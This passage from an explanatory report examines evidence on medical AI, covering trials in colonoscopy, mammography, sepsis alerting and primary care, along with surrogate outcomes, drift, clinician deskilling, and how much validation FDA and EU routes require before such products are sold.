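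A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have rated the model's writing. Measures that depend less on wording changed little. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it, and the tool did not clearly improve decisions about when to prescribe them. Average spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost to run, but the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

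The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. The University of Birmingham's headline that the tool "improved clinician decisions" somewhat overstates the evidence, since the clearest improvement was in what clinicians wrote down. Low statistical power and patients who recover anyway are enough to explain why the trial found no clear effect on treatment failure, but prescribing did not change, which suggests that the effect on care was also small.

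### More polyps found, but fewer cancers?

A surrogate outcome stands in for the one that matters to patients, usually because researchers can measure it sooner. Trials of AI in colonoscopy rely heavily on a surrogate, usually the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the doctor removes them during the colonoscopy. The AI system analyses the video and marks possible growths on the screen.

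Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, give results from several trials.

| Trial | Patients | Detection rate without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 685 | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| China, first trial | 623 | 16.5% | 28.9% |
| China, second trial | 704 | 8% | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 614 | 65.0% | 71.4% |

The difference in the British trial could be due to chance, but together the trials show convincingly that AI helps doctors find more adenomas. The baseline rates vary widely, partly because the trials enrolled different kinds of patients. The British trial, for example, mostly enrolled people who already had a positive stool test.

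However, Sánchez points out that the gain in the Italian trial was mainly in small adenomas. Doctors using AI found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients, compared with 26.5% without it, and adenomas of 6 to 9 mm in 10.6%, compared with 5.8%. Many small adenomas never become cancer. Neither this trial nor a similar one with 1,058 patients measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

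In the Italian trial, AI led doctors to find an adenoma in about 144 more patients per 1,000. The possible benefit depends on what proportion of these extra patients would otherwise have developed cancer, which these trials do not show. If it were one in 20, AI would prevent about seven cancers per 1,000 colonoscopies. If it were one in 500, AI would prevent about one cancer per 3,500 colonoscopies. In both cases, the extra patients would have growths removed, and some would have more frequent colonoscopies afterwards, with a small risk of bleeding or injury each time.

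Doctors have good reason to use the adenoma detection rate as a measure of quality, since careful examination should prevent cancers. A doctor who finds many adenomas may also be better at finding the large or flat ones that are most dangerous. Software, however, could raise the rate by the same amount just by pointing out tiny growths, which would prevent fewer cancers. A surrogate that works for comparing doctors may therefore not work for judging an AI system.

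Interval cancers in MASAI are a better surrogate because they are cancers that affected women during the trial. They still cannot show how many deaths AI would prevent, but an increase would have been a direct sign that screening with AI was missing cancers.

### What "positive" means in reviews of trials

Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of AI from across medicine and classified 40 (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Their separate counts for three types of AI add up to at least 41 positive trials, so the total of 40 is approximate. Ong and colleagues found that 22 of 31 cardiovascular trials (71%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome.

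The roughly three-quarters of trials that were positive did not all show that AI helped patients. A trial could count as positive because an app's users enjoyed exercising more, a voice assistant held people's attention, or trainee surgeons scored higher after lessons from an AI tutor. In the cardiovascular review, all six trials that measured how long a procedure or examination took found that AI saved time, which benefits a clinic but may not improve patients' heart health.

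A weak comparison group can also make a positive result more likely. Twelve of the 54 trials compared AI with no treatment or a waiting list. One of them tested a chatbot for office workers with neck and back pain, and reported that the odds of improvement were 43 times as high with the chatbot as with no intervention. Some of this difference may come from attention and encouragement, which a leaflet or weekly phone call might also provide. The participants knew whether they had the chatbot and rated their own pain, which makes an exaggerated result more likely. Chatbots and other adaptive programs had the best record in the review, with 19 of 22 trials positive, but only two of the 22 had a low risk of bias.

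The label can also understate success. One trial compared an AI lifestyle programme with human coaches for people at risk of diabetes, and about 32% of participants in each arm met the goal. The researchers had hoped for this result because the AI programme needs fewer staff, but the review classified the trial as neutral because neither arm did better. MASAI's main result would also be neutral under this rule.

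Publication bias could raise the percentages further. If 30 of 60 trials succeed, and researchers publish all the successes but only 10 of the failures, 75% of the published trials will be positive. Neither review shows that this happened. Ong and colleagues did not test for it, because too few trials measured the same outcome for the usual methods to work. Both reviews included only trials published in English. The reviewers could not find a registration for four of the cardiovascular trials, so nobody can check whether their main outcome was the one planned.

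Ong and colleagues also pooled the trials that measured similar outcomes. Across three trials of apps for high blood pressure, with 621 participants in total, systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers) fell by an average of 3.2 mm Hg. Systolic pressure is a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks. Four trials of AI that reads heart signals found no clear increase in diagnoses of heart failure. One of them, a British trial of AI stethoscopes, covered more than 1.5 million patients, over 90% of all those in the review. It found slightly fewer new diagnoses with the stethoscopes, but the difference could be due to chance.

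The most encouraging pooled result was for major events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In three trials of AI that interprets scans to guide treatment, 3.2% of patients with AI had such an event, compared with 4.3% of those without it, a relative reduction of 26% (confidence interval 4% to 42%). Leaving out any one of the trials made the result no longer statistically significant, partly because the method gives very wide intervals when only two trials remain. Ong and colleagues rate the certainty of the result as low. The pooled figure also mostly reflects one trial, of decision support for stroke in Chinese hospitals, which supplied more than 90% of the patients.

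That trial was one of only three in the cardiovascular review whose main outcome was death, a new vascular event or the return of disease. In all three, outcomes were better with AI. The stroke trial enrolled 21,603 patients and found 26% fewer new vascular events within three months. In Taiwan, a trial of 15,965 hospital patients tested an AI system that reads electrocardiograms and alerts doctors to patients at high risk. Deaths within 90 days were 17% lower, although the confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 30% reduction. The third trial found that atrial fibrillation returned less often when AI guided the procedure to treat it.

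These trials had an advantage over the Kenyan one because serious events are much more common among patients with strokes or heart disease. They show that a randomised trial can detect a benefit to patients when enough of them are at risk and doctors can treat them effectively. Three successes are too few to show how often AI will benefit patients, especially if unsuccessful trials are less likely to be published.

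## Studies of systems in routine use

Once a system is in routine use, researchers can study far more patients than any trial enrols. This matters most for rare harms. If a system seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a trial with 4,700 patients in the AI arm, like the one in Kenya, would probably include no cases, but use in a million patients would produce about 100. Routine use also involves clinicians who would not volunteer for a study, and it lasts long enough for patients, habits and software to change.

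Studies of routine use give weaker evidence of cause and effect than randomized trials because they do not randomly assign who gets the system. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, describe a study in which successful treatment of urinary tract infections rose from 75% to 80% after clinics began using AI. They rate the study at serious risk of bias because other differences between the groups or changes over time could explain the rise.

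Harms also go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that lasted from about one month to a year. Only two specified in advance which safety outcomes to measure, and none reported how often clinicians overruled the AI or relied on it.

### Older mammography software in American clinics

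In 1998, the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Early laboratory studies had measured how well such programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

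*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and Carney, 2007) analyzed records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection between 1998 and 2002.

| At the seven clinics | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| PPV | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

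The changes in sensitivity and in cancers found could have been due to chance, but the fall in specificity almost certainly was not. Biopsies rose by 20%. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every cancer the software marked.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared digital mammograms read with CAD with those read without it, using 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009. It answered two possible objections to the earlier findings, that the mammograms were mostly on film, which clinics were about to replace, and that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers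 per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. The confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 15% in cancers found, whereas the most optimistic earlier estimate was 20%.

This study was not randomised either, and radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms. Lehman and colleagues therefore also compared readings by the same 107 radiologists with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, possibly because radiologists overlook a visible cancer more easily when the software has not marked it, as an earlier reader study had found. But these radiologists typically used CAD for more than nine in ten mammograms, so the comparison depends on a small and perhaps unusual set of unaided readings. This makes the evidence that CAD did harm much weaker than the evidence that it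 did not help.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) randomly assigned 31,057 English women to have their mammograms read by one radiologist with CAD, by two radiologists, or both ways. The trial did not test whether one radiologist does better with CAD than without it, which American patients needed to know because their radiologists usually read alone. By 2015, CAD cost Americans more than $400 million a year.

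### AI-supported screening in Germany

Newer mammography software has done better in routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which reports the PRAIM study, analysed results from 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used that viewer.

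The software tags the least suspicious mammograms as normal. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judges one of these clear, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
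| Women recalled for more tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the apparent gain in cancers found and removes the apparent increase in recalls, so the result depends heavily on it. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before they chose a viewer. Some read all the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software, which had a better zoom function, for the rest, so the AI group contained more of the easy cases. The researchers had not foreseen this and had to replace their analysis plan. The new analysis accounts for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the mammogram, and gives most weight to radiologists who used both viewers.

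Easy cases should have led to fewer recalls, but the AI group had more before adjustment. A likely reason is that the radiologists who used AI most also recall more women.

The researchers checked their method with a placebo analysis, in which the adjusted difference should have been zero. It was 0.8%, but the confidence interval extended about 10% either way, so some bias could remain. The evidence from the safety net depends less on the adjustment. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its alerts, changed their assessment in 1,077 cases and found 204 cancers as a result. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

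The software may have succeeded where CAD had failed because it produced far fewer false alerts for each cancer it found. It found one cancer for every 11 alerts that radiologists saw. Lehman and colleagues estimated that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer it found.

However, about 60% of the extra cancers detected in PRAIM (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct that may never become invasive. CAD had also increased detection of this type, from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers in PRAIM, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to count, so MASAI remains the better evidence on missed cancers. PRAIM adds evidence about ordinary users because it included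 119 radiologists, regardless of experience, and mammography machines from five manufacturers.

Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. Vara updated the product ten times during the study, including three changes to the AI models, so the results are an average over several versions.

### Sepsis alerts and deaths

Two sepsis systems have better evidence on patient outcomes than the first Epic model. Johns Hopkins University developed one of them, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on its use at five hospitals, in patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

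Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it measures the effect of a quick response versus a slow one, not the effect of having TREWS. The two groups may also have differed. Sepsis is harder to recognise in someone with several other illnesses, who may wait longer for a response and also be more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but could only use what was in the records.

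*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit for the TREWS results to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design the system. It contrasts TREWS with the first Epic model. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of that model's alerts. Clinicians' involvement in the design is a plausible explanation, but the two systems also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they had from hospitals.

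The other system, COMPOSER, alerts nurses in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the two years before the alerts began with 1,152 from the five months after.

| Deaths in hospital among patients with sepsis | |
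|---|---|
| Before COMPOSER | 10.3% |
| Expected afterwards without COMPOSER | 11.4% |
| Observed afterwards | 9.5% |

The reported reduction of 1.9 percentage points is the difference between the last two figures. More than half of it comes from a statistical model's forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The simple difference between the two periods is 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. The forecast may be right, because it allowed for the season and for how ill the patients were, but both departments started using the alerts, so there was no comparison group to test it against. Deaths fell clearly at only one of the two hospitals.

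The share of patients who received the full recommended set of tests and treatments on time rose from 48% to 53%, which could explain a fall in deaths. The alerts may have caused this improvement, or staff may have paid more attention to sepsis because the hospital had just launched a new system. Five months is too short to tell whether it lasted. Patients also received antibiotics sooner when nurses responded to the alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. But nurses are more likely to do that for patients who look seriously ill, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one for TREWS.

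*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (confidence interval 9% to 29%). This makes some benefit more plausible, but pooling reduces only random error and leaves any bias the studies share. For example, if sepsis care was improving everywhere, most before-and-after studies would show fewer deaths whether or not the alerts helped.

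### When successful treatment makes warnings look false

A model that helps patients can appear to become less accurate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate without early treatment. A model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. The hospital first runs the model silently, then shows the alerts to doctors, who treat everyone flagged and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

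| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 80 | 140 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 820 | 820 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| PPV | 50% | 12.5% |

The model flags the same patients in both periods, and showing the alerts keeps 60 of them from deteriorating. But those 60 now appear in the records as false alarms. If treatment had worked for all 80, sensitivity and PPV would both be zero. A hospital that looked only at these figures might switch off a system that was protecting its patients, and a developer who retrained the model on the new records could cause it to rate such patients as low risk.

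Hospitals can reduce this problem by measuring accuracy where the alerts have not affected treatment. One way is to hide the alerts for a small, randomly chosen share of patients, which is ethical only while doctors are unsure whether the alerts help. Another is to switch the system on and off in alternate periods, as one study reviewed by Naye and colleagues did. A hospital can also compare patients whose scores are just above and just below the alert threshold. They should be almost equally ill, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. This comparison shows the effect only for patients near the threshold, not for those at highest risk.

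### When alerts add to the diagnoses they predict

The opposite error occurs when visible alerts prompt orders for cultures and antibiotics, because many studies define sepsis by those orders together with a rise in the organ failure score.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients while its alerts are hidden from doctors. Of these patients, 30 meet this definition, and six of the 30 die. Once doctors can see the alerts, they order cultures and antibiotics for more of the flagged patients as a precaution. In 20 of these additional patients, the organ failure score has risen for another reason, such as dehydration, so they now count as sepsis cases too. The 20 include one patient who dies and would have died anyway.

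The model's PPV has risen from 30% to 50%, even though its predictions have not changed. The alerts have not prevented any deaths, but the death rate among patients with sepsis has fallen from 20% (six in 30) to 14% (seven in 50).

This may have affected the COMPOSER study, which used a definition of this kind. The two departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis cases a day before the alerts and 7.9 a day afterwards. If all the extra cases were mild ones that would previously have gone unlabelled, and all those patients survived, the death rate among the rest would be about 10.5%, slightly higher than before COMPOSER. That is an extreme assumption, since the alerts ran from December to April, when infections are common, and patients' typical organ failure scores and lactate levels at the start of sepsis were the same in both periods. A safer measure would be deaths among everyone the model flags,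 whatever their diagnosis. Researchers could calculate this for the earlier period by running the model on the old records.

### Drift

Drift is a change over time in patients, equipment or medical practice that can make a model less accurate. A new virus may fill the wards with patients unlike those in the training data, a new scanner may produce sharper images, or doctors may start ordering a blood test earlier. A similar change can occur when a model moves from stored data to live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 stored mammograms. When researchers ran it at 12 sites without affecting care, the new data differed enough that its threshold needed resetting.

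The quickest way to watch for drift is to monitor a model's inputs and outputs. For example, staff can track how often a test result is missing or what share of patients the model flags. Vara set its thresholds so that the software would tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In PRAIM, the figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. If the share tagged as normal suddenly fell to 40%, staff should check whether a clinic had changed its machines.

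Monitoring a model's inputs and scores does not require diagnoses, so it can raise a concern within days, but it cannot show whether accuracy has changed. A sepsis model may flag more patients in a bad flu season because more patients really are ill. Conversely, a better treatment may lower the death rate without changing the model's inputs or scores, which leaves its predicted risks too high.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is more direct but slower, because outcomes such as interval cancers take years to appear. A single hospital may also have too few cases to notice a decline quickly. If a model produces 100 alerts a month and its true PPV is 20%, the number of correct alerts will usually vary between 12 and 28 by chance, so a fall in PPV to 15% would be hard to see in one month's figures. With a year's 1,200 alerts, chance would usually move the observed PPV by only about two percentage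 points either way.

Even with enough cases, fewer deaths than predicted may mean either that the model is out of date or that clinicians are acting on its warnings. To tell which, staff also need to record what clinicians did after each alert.

Some models can decline to make a prediction for unfamiliar patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed COMPOSER to label a case "indeterminate" if the patient's data differ too much from its training data because of an error, missing results or drift. This reduces false alarms, and a growing share of indeterminate cases could be a sign of drift. But an evaluation has to count these cases, as it does rejected images.

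Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, list weak plans for monitoring drift among the persistent barriers to using AI in emergency departments. Of the 20 studies whose evaluation methods they could compare, only two assessed a system after it was introduced.

### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

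Long use of AI may also change how well clinicians work without it. Sánchez describes a study of this by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

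A fall of that size would matter to patients, since doctors would find an adenoma in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 colonoscopies. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season. Sánchez calls the result an early signal.

A Norwegian study found no clear loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The study measured skill by how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

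| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's results changed after AI by more than chance could explain. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The interval in the Polish study runs from 47% to 11% lower. The two intervals overlap, so both results are compatible with a modest loss of skill.

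The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are easy to miss and which doctors may come to rely on AI to find. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. All 13 doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so neither study can show what happens to doctors who learn the procedure with AI from the start and may never become as skilled at working without it.

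## How much clinical validation products have had, and how much they need

Most medical AI products have had far less testing than the mammography and colonoscopy software in the studies above. Several teams have audited the products on sale, and hospitals have reported in surveys how often they do their own testing of models.

### Devices cleared in the United States

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They took trial registration numbers from the FDA's public device summaries, looked up those trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, and ran an automated search for published studies of patient outcomes.

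| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row counts trials whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another surrogate. Manufacturers sponsored 32 of the 34, and only nine enrolled more than 500 people. The paper describes all 34 as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

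These counts are probably too low. An FDA summary describes the evidence a manufacturer had at clearance, so it may not mention a trial that a university began later. The search for papers used terms such as "mortality" and "readmission" and could miss a trial like MASAI, which measured interval cancers. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered only 691 devices but found 53 with prospective data and six with randomised trials. Even if the number of devices with evidence on patient outcomes were ten times what Abulibdeh and colleagues found, the share would be only about 2%.

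A device without such a trial may still have had some clinical validation. A program meant to measure heart volume, for example, does its job if its measurements are accurate. Audits that count accuracy studies give much higher figures. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices (56%). Most such studies use existing data. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 69% of devices had a retrospective analysis, 9% had a formal trial and 23% had no clinical testing.

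### Products sold in Europe

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for papers on 173 radiology products on the European market in March 2023 and sorted the papers by Fryback and Thornbury's six levels of efficacy. About 66% of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. But only 31% had evidence at level 3 (whether the software changes a radiologist's diagnosis) or higher. Fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the vendor, and 16% were prospective.

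Evidence accumulates after a product goes on sale. Among the 85 products covered by both audits, the share with evidence at level 3 or higher rose from 20% to 43%. The search ended before the main results of MASAI and PRAIM, though Antonissen and colleagues say such studies remain concentrated in breast imaging. Pathology had less evidence. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* found a published external validation for 42% of 26 approved products.

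### Do untested devices cause more problems?

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's records of recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

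Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their raw figures, which also suggest another explanation.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Hardware can overheat or break, and a clinical study of the software would not prevent that. If devices with hardware are also less likely to report a clinical study, the hardware could explain part of the difference in recall rates. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and many other factors, and estimated that the recall rate was 1.39 times as high when information about a clinical study was missing. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no link, but their statistical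 method pulls uncertain effects towards zero and may understate a real one.

Neither study shows that more trials would have prevented recalls. Among the recalled devices in the study by Lee and colleagues, those with prospective validation averaged about as many recalls (2.0) as those with retrospective validation (1.9). Recalls are also a poor measure of usefulness, because a manufacturer has no reason to recall a program that works as described but helps nobody.

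### How many hospitals test models themselves

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of American hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI built into their record systems. Those hospitals reported the following checks:

| | All or most models | Some or few models |
|---|---|---|
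| Accuracy | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% |

MedTech Dive reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive models in the 2023 survey had checked them for accuracy on their own data. Chang and colleagues give 80% for that year, but 63% for hospitals that checked all or most of their models. The difference between 61% and 80% is probably mostly due to how hospitals that checked only a few models were counted.

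The survey does not show how good the checks were. A hospital could answer yes after a six-month silent trial or after looking through a few dozen records. The survey also covered models for billing and scheduling. About half of the hospitals did not respond, and 15% of respondents with predictive AI did not know whether anyone had checked its accuracy. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, rural hospitals and those serving the poorest areas test less often than well-resourced ones. Many of the hospitals that test less often also have too few patients to test a model well.

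Use of generative AI, which produces text such as notes and messages, has grown faster than research on how much it is tested. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of consultations. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification that covers validation and monitoring of AI, but it is voluntary (HIT Consultant, 2026).

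### Studies of language models

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data, but not a prospective randomised trial | 1,029 | 22% |
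| Prospective randomised trials | 19 | 0.4% |

The team used a language model to help find and classify the studies, so some may be misclassified. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30. The count covers studies rather than products and ends before the Kenyan trial of AI Consult appeared in June 2026. A few more trials would hardly change the proportions, though. Researchers were publishing about three papers a day on language models in medicine, and fewer than one in 200 was a prospective randomised trial.

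### Why manufacturers seldom need a trial

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which 668 of the 691 devices in the benefit-risk audit used. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. Devices with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

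Products can form a long chain in which each is judged equivalent to the one before it. Suppose program A enters the market after an accuracy test on stored scans. The maker of program B then shows that B is equivalent to A, and the maker of program C shows that C is equivalent to B. The FDA may ask for test results at each step, but none of the three companies has to show that patients benefit. A company that paid for a trial would also help its competitors, who could cite its product as their predicate.

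Regulators also accept existing data as clinical validation. The IMDRF's 2017 text lets a manufacturer collect new clinical data or cite earlier studies, either of the same intended use or of a different one if it can justify applying the results. For a program that reads scans, old images with known diagnoses may be enough.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also give financial reasons for limited clinical validation. Investors reward clearance, insurers often pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes, and trials are expensive. These explanations are plausible, but their audit did not measure how much each matters.

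Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must have clinical evidence and a monitoring plan before it can apply the CE mark, which allows sale across the EU. That evidence can be published data on an equivalent device. The manufacturer's file is not public, so a hospital usually cannot see whether the evidence comes from a trial or from a test on stored scans. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* notes that the regulation does not specify how to study an AI device.

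### Software outside device regulation

Some clinical software needs no FDA clearance in the United States, because a 2016 law excludes certain programs from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. To be excluded, a program must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as test results or guidelines, and it must advise health professionals rather than patients. The fourth condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that professionals can review the basis for each recommendation, so they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

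A program that reads mammograms is therefore a device, but one that compares laboratory results with published guidelines and shows a doctor its reasoning may not be. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that software that is not a device does not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after it is sold.

The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. It replaced a 2022 version that critics thought was stricter than the law. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026).

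The fourth condition can be met even if doctors never check the advice, as long as they are able to. Studies of users show why this is a weakness. ChatGPT's errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, so a written explanation may be a weak safeguard on a busy ward.

Hospitals also build their own models, and half of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had at least one. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

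### When accuracy is enough

Few people think every product needs a randomised trial. Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006) set out a useful rule for diagnostic tests in general in *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test*. Under their rule, the need for a trial depends on which patients a new test finds.

Suppose an existing test finds 80 of every 100 people with a disease, and trials have shown that treatment helps those 80. If a new program finds the same people but raises fewer false alarms, an accuracy study is enough, because the benefit of treating them is already known. If the program also finds 15 more people, nobody has tested treatment in those 15. Their disease may be milder, and treatment might do them more harm than good. An accuracy study is then enough only if the extra cases are of the same kind and stage as the others, or if treatment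 is known to work across the whole range of cases.

The MASAI breast screening trial illustrates the need for clinical validation. Radiologists using AI found more cancers, but no accuracy figure could show whether finding them helped patients.

The rule also assumes that a given result leads to the same treatment whichever test produced it. That is reasonable when one blood test replaces another, but less so for software that advises a person. Older mammography software, for example, did well in laboratory studies but not in clinics. Thresholds and patients also matter, because a hospital that lowers an alert threshold will treat people whom the original studies left out.

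Applied to the products in earlier sections, the argument suggests roughly the following:

| Product | Is the benefit of acting on a correct result known? | Evidence that would probably be enough |
|---|---|---|
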